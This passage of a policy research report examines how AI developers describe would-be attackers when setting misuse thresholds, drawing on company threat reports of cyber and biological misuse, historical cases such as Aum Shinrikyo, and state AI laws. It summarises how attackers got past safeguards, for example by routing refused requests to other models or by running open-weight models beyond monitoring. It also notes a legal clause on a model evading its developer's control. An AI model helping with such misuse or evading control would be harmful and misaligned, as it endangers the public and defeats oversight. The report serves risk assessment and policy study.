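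Anthropic goes further and claims that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, offer the best numerical evidence for this. They studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combined the actor's intent, skill and evasion with the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill would account for about 8 percent of the variation in the rest (0.28²).

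But Claude graded the actors' skill from their prompts and use of tools. An expert who gives brief instructions and lets the model do the work might look like an amateur. The score also doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows how these people would have done without Claude. The result is a reason not to rely on skill alone when describing a cyber attacker. It is much weaker evidence that beginners now succeed as often as professionals, and it has little bearing on biological weapons, which need laboratory work.

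### New attackers and faster old ones

AI can raise the number of attackers (*N* in the harm formula) or the number of attempts each one makes (*a*). Most of the detailed cases concern people who were already attackers. ShinyHunters was known for large data thefts, and Anthropic's findings about GTG-20006 fit public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, an established Russian group. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, had been breaking into hotel booking and financial companies before it attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, using much the same method each time.

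That pace is hard to reconcile with the SaferAI models of cyber risk, in which attempts per attacker were never the largest factor. But the models estimated the effect of AI in late 2025, and a published case is likely to be unusually fast.

Reports from other companies also suggest that AI mainly helps existing attackers. In October 2025, OpenAI observed that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said in November 2026 that attackers mostly still exploit known, unpatched flaws, but much faster and on a much larger scale (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*). In one case Mandiant investigated, a suspected criminal planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to Help Net Security's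 *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

The Russian operators that OpenAI banned in October used ChatGPT mostly for the mundane task of writing reports to their superiors, and generating fake material was a minority of their work, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

There is also some evidence of newcomers. The ransomware seller apparently could not have written his product alone. Guru and colleagues saw more people with low or medium skill using models during live break-ins, not just to prepare for them. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) also describes criminals with limited technical expertise expanding their operations. But Microsoft attributes this first to automation and ready-made tools, and says AI adds to the trend.

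An established group is also easier to recognise than a newcomer, because investigators can match its methods to earlier attacks. A first-time attacker may look like an established one that investigators have not identified. To know which effect is larger, developers would have to find out what each person did before using AI.

### Biological and chemical misuse

Anthropic's September report contains five biological cases. The company believes it is the first to publish evidence of possible misuse of its own platform for biological weapons development. It withholds the names of the institutions and countries and does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

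| Research | Help from Claude | Anthropic's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya more transmissible | Editing research documents and writing code for the access platform | Blocked the original request |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Study design, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Confined the work to weaker models |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | A full grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
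| A collection of venom toxins, and software to optimise them | Building both | Largely did not block it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Computational work and progress reports | Largely did not block it |

Anthropic estimates that its models gave the researcher only limited, mostly clerical help with bird flu, because the researcher could use only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are older or smaller models. This is the company's own judgement, but it is consistent with those models' weaker results in biology tests.

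These users were trained researchers, most with links to state institutions and several with access to laboratories, so none resembles the chemistry graduate or the beginner in CB-1. In skill and backing, they are closer to the well-resourced group that Meta describes upgrading a known agent, or to the state programmes that Anthropic named in its 2025 threshold and left out of the 2026 versions. There is no proof that they wanted a weapon, and the same experiments could help someone develop a vaccine.

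Novices may still be trying to misuse the models. Anthropic chose to report on users who could plausibly claim a peaceful purpose, because it thinks openly stated malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user. A novice who simply asked for a weapon would therefore be less likely to appear in its report, even if such requests were common.

The September report has no separate section on chemical weapons, although its two toxin cases come close to the subject. Its other weapons cases concern conventional arms, including the purchase of goods for Russian military customers. OpenAI's published cases give even less information on chemical and biological misuse. The table of contents of OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), lists scams, a targeting operation and covert influence campaigns, but no chemical or biological case.

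Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity by what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both peaceful and harmful use. This search is more useful than the five cases for estimating frequency, because it covers a defined period and population. But it counts research efforts rather than attempts to make a weapon, and Anthropic doesn't say how many concerned it.

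### Why case counts are not attack rates

Suppose *R* attacks take place in a year. A share *u* of the attackers use a particular company's model, the company detects a share *d* of those, and it publishes a share *s* of what it detects. The number of published cases is then

*R* × *u* × *d* × *s*.

If a company publishes 12 cases, and *u* is between 20 and 60 percent, *d* between 10 and 80 percent, and *s* between 5 and 50 percent, the true number of attacks could be anywhere from 50 to 12,000. (These ranges are invented, but developers have published nothing that would narrow them much.)

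Counts of accounts are no easier to interpret than counts of cases. Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at the peak of its campaign to copy Claude's abilities, according to Anthropic, while a single account in the smallpox-related case served over a dozen unrelated customers. Counting accounts would therefore greatly overstate the number of actors in the Alibaba case and understate it in the smallpox-related one. Some attackers also come back under new names, and others use several companies' models, so the same group could appear in two companies' reports.

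Better detection can make a threat appear to worsen when it hasn't. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 to 56 percent between the first and second halves of their study, and they acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed. For example, if a company detects 20 percent of 1,000 low-risk attackers and 20 percent of 500 higher-risk attackers, it finds 200 and 100, so a third of those it finds are higher-risk. If the attackers stay the same but the company's detection rate for the higher-risk group alone rises to 51 percent, that share rises to 56 percent (255 of 455).

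Guru and colleagues saw more requests for work inside victims' networks, which is some evidence that the attackers changed too. But their sample included only the 832 accounts with enough detail to classify, and a live break-in probably leaves more detail than a request for a short script. Anthropic is also training its classifiers to look for the techniques associated with high scores, so the share could rise again next year for that reason alone.

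A developer's failure to observe a type of misuse is also weak evidence that it isn't happening. On 8 September 2026, Google reported that its analysts had not yet seen anyone deploy a fully autonomous attack pipeline. On 16 November, they reported the first attackers to automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws without human involvement, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. The later report covers the third quarter of the year, so some of that activity may already have been under way when Google published the earlier one. Anthropic's September report describes agents attacking live websites without supervision. The two companies may define autonomy differently or have seen different attackers.

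Developers see the least misuse from people who run open-weight models. Ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli press report on Google's September findings, describes a Chinese espionage group that installs such models on its victims' servers. This gives the group free computing power and lets it avoid the monitoring of a commercial service. Stronger safeguards may also move misuse out of a developer's view. The platform in the chikungunya case began sending other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse. After such a change, Anthropic's count of misuse could fall while the research continued.

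Even a detected attacker's own records can be misleading. OpenAI found that the Russian operators had asked ChatGPT to help them find events they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims, and it did not identify who was ultimately behind the campaign. An analyst who trusted the operators' internal reports would overestimate how often they acted and how often they succeeded.

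### Figures that would allow an estimate

A developer could publish several figures that would help analysts estimate an attack rate without revealing how any particular attack worked.

| Figure | What it would help with |
|---|---|
| All accounts banned for each kind of misuse, by month | Showing how small a selection the published cases are |
| Estimated number of attackers behind those accounts | Avoiding the error of counting one attacker thousands of times |
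| Share of staged test attackers that the company detects | Estimating how many real ones it misses |
| Dates of major changes in detection | Separating more attacks from better detection |
| How far each attacker got, including failures | Estimating the chance of success |
| Each attacker's skill, team and earlier record | Comparing real attackers with the profiles, and counting newcomers |

Companies could also estimate how many attackers they miss by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose that in a year a company finds 40 groups of attackers through classifiers and 20 through outside tips, with 10 groups on both lists. The classifiers caught half of the groups found through tips. If they catch half of all groups, the total is about 80 (40 / 0.5). The company knows of 50, so it has missed about 30.

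This calculation assumes that a group found one way is no more likely to be found the other way. But a careless group is probably easier to find both ways, so the true total would be higher than 80. Anthropic already has both kinds of source needed for this calculation. For example, it discovered a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators.

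A single developer can't measure *u*, because it doesn't see attackers who use other models. Firms that investigate break-ins could help by publishing how many of their cases involved AI and, where they can tell, which model. This would work better for ransomware than for biological weapons, where there may be no break-in or other visible event to investigate.

### Effects on thresholds and profiles

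These reports have clearly affected safeguards. Guru and colleagues describe new classifiers for high-risk behaviour, automatic blocking on Anthropic's most capable models, and a verification programme for people who do legitimate security work. After the biological cases, Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users. But we found no evidence that any threat intelligence report had changed a capability threshold or an actor profile.

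Anthropic investigated several of the biological cases in May 2026, the same month it rewrote CB-2. The brief explanation of the rewrite in the policy's list of changes doesn't mention these cases.

One defence of this is that thresholds concern catastrophes that haven't happened yet, while most reported cases involve theft, fraud and propaganda, so a company that waited for a case before describing an attacker would be too late. But past cases can help correct a profile, as when the NRC added a vehicle bomb to its design basis threat after the 1993 incidents. With each threat intelligence report, an AI developer could state which of its profiles the new cases fit and which attackers fit none of them. Every hacker in Anthropic's September report would have fit none, because its July policy had no cyber threshold.

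## The intelligence that developers lack

A developer can see what people do with its own model, but not whom they meet, what they buy or which plots the police stop. Police forces and intelligence agencies can collect that information, and the IAEA wants states to use it when they assess threats to nuclear sites.

### What a state can collect

| Source | Part of an actor profile it would inform | Nearest thing a developer has |
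|---|---|---|
| Intercepted communications | Intent, and how committed a group is | Users' conversations with its own model |
| Informants and defectors | Intent, team size, inside help | Tips from outsiders |
| Knowledge of foreign weapons programmes | Skill, and which specialists are missing | Published research, advice from former officials |
| Foiled and abandoned plots | Number of groups, and how far each got | Court records, accounts it has banned |
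| Purchases and bank transfers | Funding, equipment, materials | Whatever users mention buying |

Developers have one advantage, which is access to conversations that an intelligence agency may need a court order to read. But a question about growing bacteria means little by itself, and much more if the person asking belongs to a group that has just bought laboratory equipment under a false name. The developer may know only about the question and the state only about the purchase, so neither notices the plot.

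The gap is smaller for cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers build their threat models from past attacks, such as the NotPetya malware attack, and from Mandiant's reports on the break-ins it investigates. Biological attacks are far too rare for anyone to publish a similar report on them.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented case of a rich group trying to make such weapons is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that came to believe it should hasten the end of the world. In *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), the staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put the group's assets at more than $1 billion, up from about $4.3 million in 1989. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the group was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied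 veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor.

The biological programme failed completely. In 1990, members sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin from trucks near two US naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament. In 1993, they released what was supposed to be anthrax. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, including members who accidentally breathed in the material. Bleek thinks the group most likely never obtained a harmful strain of either bacterium. Even with one, it would probably have failed to grow or spread it.

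Aum did better with chemistry. It made enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill seven people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the group, explained the difference in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

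Aum doesn't fit neatly into Anthropic's CB-1 or CB-2 threshold. Its leading scientists had more training than the beginner in CB-1. It had far more money than the "well-resourced team" in CB-2, but less suitable expertise, because its leading biologist had trained on viruses and was working with bacteria. It also wanted known weapons, which CB-2 does not cover.

The Aum case supports Anthropic's view that a team with enough money can still lack the necessary expertise. It also gives some support to CB-2's requirement that the model make up for the missing specialist at every stage. Aum had problems throughout, so a model that solved one would have left the others. But a better team might have only one serious problem, and a model that solved it could be enough.

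Aum was an unusual group, which makes it a weak basis for a general rule. Bleek attributes its failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the work, and a more patient group might have done better. Aum kept trying after its failures and ended up using chemical weapons instead of biological ones. A profile of an attacker interested only in biology would not have covered this switch.

Much of what outsiders know about the biological programme comes from interviews with former leaders, some on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). Apparently nobody had questioned them about it in detail before, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical attacks. A developer can now read for free which steps a rich group failed at, but this information became public some 16 years after the subway attack.

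### The anthrax letters

Anthrax letters mailed in the United States in September and October 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins sent them alone. Ivins worked at an army laboratory for infectious diseases, where he looked after the flask of anthrax that investigators identified as the source. He had the expertise, equipment and bacteria that Aum lacked, and he needed no funding beyond his job.

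Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) summarises an outside review, which found the scientific evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not rule out others. The reviewers did not see classified material or judge whether Ivins was guilty.

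If the Justice Department is right, an AI model would have added almost nothing to what Ivins could already do, and only the laboratory's own security could have stopped him. An uplift threshold can't address such a person, however carefully a developer writes the attacker profile.

The case also shows how hard it can be to identify even the type of attacker. Investigators conducted more than 10,000 interviews and examined over 1,000 possible suspects. For the first few years, they did not know whether a state, a terrorist organisation or an individual was responsible. The letters included slogans that suggested Islamist terrorists. An official who revised an actor profile in late 2001 based on the letters would probably have described a foreign group instead of an American scientist.

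### What the open record leaves out

Public cases are fairly good evidence of what attackers need and where they fail, but much poorer evidence of how many groups are trying. Writing in about 2011, Bleek knew of only two attempts by non-state attackers to make biological agents and spread them through the air: Aum's and the anthrax letters.

Two attempts in about 20 years could reflect a true average anywhere from one every 80 years to one every three. This is a 95 percent range, assuming that attempts begin independently and at a constant rate, and its highest rate is about 30 times its lowest. If, hypothetically, intelligence agencies knew of three more attempts that the police stopped or the attackers abandoned, the range would narrow to between one every 12 years and one every 1.7 years, and the highest rate would be only about seven times the lowest. A list of foiled plots would therefore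 be valuable even if it contained no names or methods.

With so few cases, a single dramatic one can also distort expectations. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that, in the alarm after Aum's attacks, several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years. Nothing on that scale happened in that time.

### The channels that exist

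Developers and governments already exchange some information, mostly about models and safeguards.

| Channel | What developers provide | What they get back |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | Models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Feedback on the tests |
| Testing by the UK's AISI | Models and, in Anthropic's case, its classifiers' scores | Weaknesses that the testers find |
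| Anthropic's work with the US nuclear security agency | Models to test, and results from a classifier | Signs of nuclear misuse, example prompts and checks on the classifier |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Jailbreaks, threats to models and dangerous capabilities, for other members | The same, from other members |

CAISI signed its newest agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. CAISI's older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in revised form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Experts from several agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback. The aims NIST lists include improving the government's understanding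 of AI capabilities, but not the companies' understanding of attackers.

The agreements do allow tests in classified settings, so intelligence could affect the results indirectly. An evaluator who knew which step had held up a foreign weapons programme could ask the model about that step. The company might then learn only that its model did worryingly well on a secret test. That result would help the company decide whether to add safeguards, but the company would still not know which attacker the evaluator had in mind.

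The US nuclear security agency, the NNSA, has given more specific help. It began testing Claude in April 2024, in a top secret environment according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries in a test on invented prompts and raised no false alarms. It raised some false alarms on real conversations, when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons.

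This is the clearest public example of a government turning secret knowledge into something a developer can use. But the list describes what misuse looks like, and in its account Anthropic doesn't mention any information about who might attempt it, how many such people there are or what resources they have.

Governments are not yet part of the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which its six member companies signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that members may use the information they receive for "threat actor profiling", among other safety purposes. But the agreement defines "threats" as attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them, which covers people trying to steal a model better than people trying to make a weapon. Information about weapons falls mainly under dangerous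 capabilities, a category that concerns the model rather than the attacker.

According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have shared safety protocols, collections of jailbreaks and information about security flaws. This can help one company recognise an attack that another has already seen, but it can't reveal activity that none of them sees, such as purchases of laboratory equipment. The Forum wants to add other AI companies and is exploring ways to share information with governments.

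### Obstacles to sharing more

Classification is the most obvious obstacle. An employee with a security clearance can read a secret assessment but can't discuss it with colleagues who lack one, and those colleagues may be the ones who build the classifiers or write the thresholds. The United States normally grants clearances only to its citizens, but AI companies recruit worldwide, and Google DeepMind is based in London. Anthropic, for example, probably couldn't share a secret annex to its risk report with all of the 200 or more employees who now receive the full version.

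The NNSA and Anthropic worked around part of this problem. The agency wrote its list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. To protect its users' data, Anthropic tested the classifier on invented prompts instead of real conversations. The same approach could work for actor profiles, because a developer needs a group's approximate size, skill and budget more than the group's name or the source of the information.

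Companies also worry about liability. If an agency warns a developer about a type of attacker and the developer does nothing, victims might later use the warning against it in court. But acting on a mistaken warning can harm an innocent person. During the anthrax investigation, the FBI's interest in another scientist, Steven Hatfill, became widely known, and the FBI later cleared him. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties or triggers a duty to report. This is a real incentive problem, though the Forum represents the companies that would have to report.

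Antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on. If rival companies jointly decided which attackers to plan for, they would also influence how much each spends on safeguards and when it can release a model. The Forum worked with its members' lawyers to define what they could share, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. An official profile would largely avoid the problem, because a government would give companies the same description and they would not have to negotiate one with each other.

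The government has its own reason for caution, since a profile can reveal what it knows. If an official description suddenly included a new method of attack, a group planning to use that method might conclude that someone had informed on it. People do infer what a government knows from its official actions, sometimes wrongly. A declassified CIA assessment describes a Japanese magazine article that claimed Aum planned to kill President Clinton. Among its evidence, the article cited extra security in Washington as a sign that American agencies believed in the plot. The CIA considered such reports speculation.

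Officials could reduce this risk by revising the profile on fixed dates and including some abilities that no attacker has yet shown, as the IAEA recommends for other reasons. Readers could not then assume that each addition came from a secret source. Officials could also read a developer's own profile and reply only that it leaves out a serious type of attacker. That would reveal less than a full description, although a long series of such replies could still narrow down what the government knows.

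### Whether agencies would know enough

All this effort would be wasted if intelligence agencies miss the attackers who matter, and they have missed some who were easier to notice than a lone chemistry graduate would be. Aum had thousands of members, yet a senior American law enforcement official told Senate investigators that "they weren't on our radar screen." The suspect in the anthrax case worked for the government.

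Aum did leave traces, however. The Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told* reports that Aum sought high-tech equipment through a New York office, weapons of mass destruction in Russia and uranium ore in Australia. When it released its supposed anthrax in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations heard that Japanese law and official reluctance made it very hard for the police to investigate a religious group. The authorities therefore failed to use evidence that no AI company would have had.

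An agency can also improve a profile when it discovers a group too late to stop it. If it learns about a plot a year after the members gave up, it can still report how many people were involved, what they spent and where they got stuck.

The objection is much stronger for lone attackers than for teams, because a team has to recruit people, buy equipment and communicate, and each of these gives an agency a chance to notice it. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a well-funded team is working on a weapon and, separately, the same chance that a lone attacker is. An agency would detect the team 70 percent of the time and the lone attacker 10 percent of the time. If it detects nothing, the chance that there is a team falls to about 3 percent (0.03 / 0.93), but the chance that there is a lone attacker falls only to about 9 percent (0.09 / 0.99).

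Intelligence would therefore probably improve the attacker profile behind CB-2 more than the one behind CB-1. It would help most with state weapons programmes, which agencies may watch for decades and whose weaknesses a company would struggle to guess. For the lone graduate, the developer's own records may be the better source, because his conversations with the model could be the first evidence he leaves.

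## Harm definitions in law and actor definitions in company policy

American states have begun to regulate the most capable AI models. Their laws define a level of harm and the ways a model could contribute to it, but they do not describe the people who might misuse a model, which leaves each company to decide which attackers to plan for.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to serious harm in a single incident. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property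 damage. The model must contribute in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition doesn't mention an attacker's skill, money, team or motive. "Expert-level" describes the quality of the model's help, which a beginner or a professor could receive. The law can therefore cover attackers no company thought of, but it doesn't specify whom an evaluator should recruit for an uplift trial.

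SB 53 sets a rough baseline by excluding information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The exclusion applies whether or not the user could find the information. A procedure in an obscure journal counts as public even if a chemistry graduate would never have come across it. Advice on why the graduate's own attempt failed is less likely to be public in a similar form, so the exclusion probably doesn't cover it.

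The definition also has a gap in cybersecurity. Suppose criminals use a model to carry out a ransomware attack, approving each step, and cause $2 billion in damage. The cyberattack clause doesn't apply because people supervised the model, and the weapons clause doesn't cover hacking tools. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, people set the direction and controlled the final download, so lawyers could argue about whether their oversight was "meaningful".

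Because the limit applies to a "single incident," ten separate attacks that each killed 20 people would cause 200 deaths without any of them reaching it. An earlier version of the bill required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

### How the law enforces a company's own thresholds

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Each penalty is therefore at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company with these duties.

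This makes an actor profile indirectly enforceable. If a company promised in its framework to test its model against five novices working for a year, but tested only one novice for a month, the attorney general could argue that it had broken the law. If it had promised only to consider "novices", the same test would probably comply. A company that wants to avoid penalties therefore has a reason to keep its profiles vague.

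The company can also change its framework without the state's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. That review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk.

### New York and Illinois

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), came closer to describing an attacker. It required developers to describe protections against theft and misuse of their models, "including by sophisticated actors". It counted harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented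 or reduced it.

Under that rule, a company's actor profiles could have been evidence against it. A developer whose policy described someone like the chemistry graduate would have struggled to call his attack unforeseeable. But the rule might also have discouraged companies from describing attackers.

New York's governor signed the first version in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), drops both passages and adopts California's definition. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

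| Law | Deaths or serious injuries | Time to report an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 | 15 days | $1 million |
| New York, first version | 100 or more | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
| New York, as amended | More than 50 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

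The Illinois penalties come from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier. All four texts also set a financial limit of about $1 billion.

Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed its first chamber, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the company and can read unredacted copies of its published documents. The auditor assesses whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, which include following its own framework. An auditor could therefore find that a company had tested its model against a weaker attacker than its framework described, but would not have to judge whether the attacker in the framework was realistic.

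### The federal bill

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. It also had not overridden the state laws. The main attempts to override them were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

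The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would use similar thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), it replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance "not otherwise publicly available" and adds cyber weapons. These changes could extend the definition to criminals who supervise a model during a ransomware attack and to help below expert level, though the bill still doesn't describe an attacker.

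As introduced in July, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. In November, Trahan released an outline under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may advance the new version without her Republican co-author. Deciding which law is more protective could be difficult, since a state might define catastrophic risk more narrowly than the federal law but require stricter audits.

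### The EU Code of Practice

Companies can follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code appears to come closer to describing an attacker. It treats lower barriers for malicious actors as part of the risk from weapons, and it seems to call for companies to state which threat actors their security must withstand.

OpenAI's governance framework, which also serves as its public summary under the code, uses similar wording about barriers. It describes weapons risks as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the potential impact of an attack. The term "malicious actors" indicates a motive but not the attackers' skill, budget or team size, so an evaluator would still need a fuller profile.

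A duty to name the threat actors would be more like a design basis threat, because a company would have to design its security to stop a specified adversary. But the company would choose that adversary itself, which a nuclear operator can't do. Because the duty would concern security, the company would also describe people who steal or tamper with a model more fully than people who ask it for help with a weapon.

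The security section of OpenAI's public summary lists encryption, access controls, staff screening and outside tests. It discusses insiders but doesn't specify which criminal groups or state agencies the measures should stop. OpenAI may specify them in the full version, in which case a regulator could use it to design a mock attack.

### OpenAI's two levels of harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its governance framework define a novice the same way but set different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" only $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is 40 times as high for casualties and 200 times as high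 for damage.

The same description of a person can be used at both levels, but a test result for one level may not hold for the other. An attacker who wants to kill 60 people needs less material than one who wants to kill thousands, and can make more mistakes and still succeed. The made-up figures below show how a model could help the same chemistry graduate with the smaller attack but barely help him with the larger one.

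| Result of an attempt | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths | 0.1% | 2% | 1.9 percentage points |
| Thousands of deaths | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 percentage points |

If OpenAI counted one percentage point as meaningful help, the model would reach the threshold at the legal level of harm and fall far below it at the higher level. The definition of a novice refers only to creating "known biological or chemical threats", so evaluators must decide how deadly the threat has to be. OpenAI could settle this by using the lower level in both documents. It may already do something similar in practice, since it says its safety measures address many risks below its definition of severe harm.

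OpenAI's governance framework also shortens California's legal definition, mentioning only fatalities where California counts deaths and serious injuries together. This difference matters for chemical weapons. Aum Shinrikyo's subway attack killed 13 people and injured thousands. It would pass California's limit if at least 38 of the injured were seriously hurt, but it would not pass a limit of 50 fatalities. OpenAI presumably counts injuries too, because it says the framework covers catastrophic risks as California defines them, but an evaluator who relied on the shorter wording could miss an attack like Aum's.

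### Anthropic's separate compliance documents

Anthropic keeps its policy and its legal compliance further apart. In a footnote to its policy, it explains that "catastrophic risk" refers to the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and not to any legal definition. It addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks.

This lets Anthropic focus its policy on the worst outcomes without rewriting it whenever a legislature changes a number. But it makes the CB-1 threshold harder to interpret, because CB-1 concerns weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and almost no chemical weapon could destabilise global systems. Anthropic presumably means something less extreme here, though the policy doesn't give a figure.

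The separation may also affect which promises a state can enforce. California can penalise a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, whereas Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If a promise about CB-2 appeared only in the policy, breaking it might not in itself violate the law. California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so the attorney general might still have a case if the promise misled people.

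### Sixty deaths and a trained expert

Suppose an experienced chemist with a modest budget is making a known chemical weapon. He could probably finish the work alone, but a model helps him solve one problem sooner. He then kills 60 people in a single attack, with no other serious injuries and little property damage.

| Definition | Are 60 deaths enough? | Is slight help to an expert enough? |
|---|---|---|
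| California, Illinois, and New York as amended | Yes | If the help was expert-level, not public, and a material contribution |
| New York, first version | No | If it materially enabled the harm |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Yes | If it was not public and contributed materially |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Yes | No, minor help to experts is in the lowest tier |
| OpenAI, High | No | No, the threshold concerns novices |
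| Anthropic, CB-1 | Not stated | No, the threshold concerns people with basic training |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | No | No, the model must replace a specialist for a new weapon |
| Google DeepMind, both weapons levels | Unclear | Unclear, because the profile gives no skill level |
| Meta, outcome 2 | Probably not | No, it concerns well-resourced groups |

The state laws and the federal bill could cover this attack, but none of the company thresholds clearly does. OpenAI's governance framework comes closest, because it includes the harm the attack would cause, though not the kind of help the chemist receives. Safeguards meant for novices might still hinder the chemist.

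Whether the state laws apply may depend on what "materially contribute" means. One way to assess it is to ask how many successful attacks would have failed without the model. With *p*₀ and *p*₁ again as the chances of success without and with the model, and assuming that the model never turns a success into a failure, that share is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

If the model raised the chemist's chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, only about 2 percent of his successes would depend on the model (0.02 / 0.82). If it raised a novice's chance from 0.1 to 1 percent, 90 percent of the novice's successes would depend on it (0.009 / 0.01). It would therefore be much easier to blame the model for a novice's successful attack than for the chemist's.

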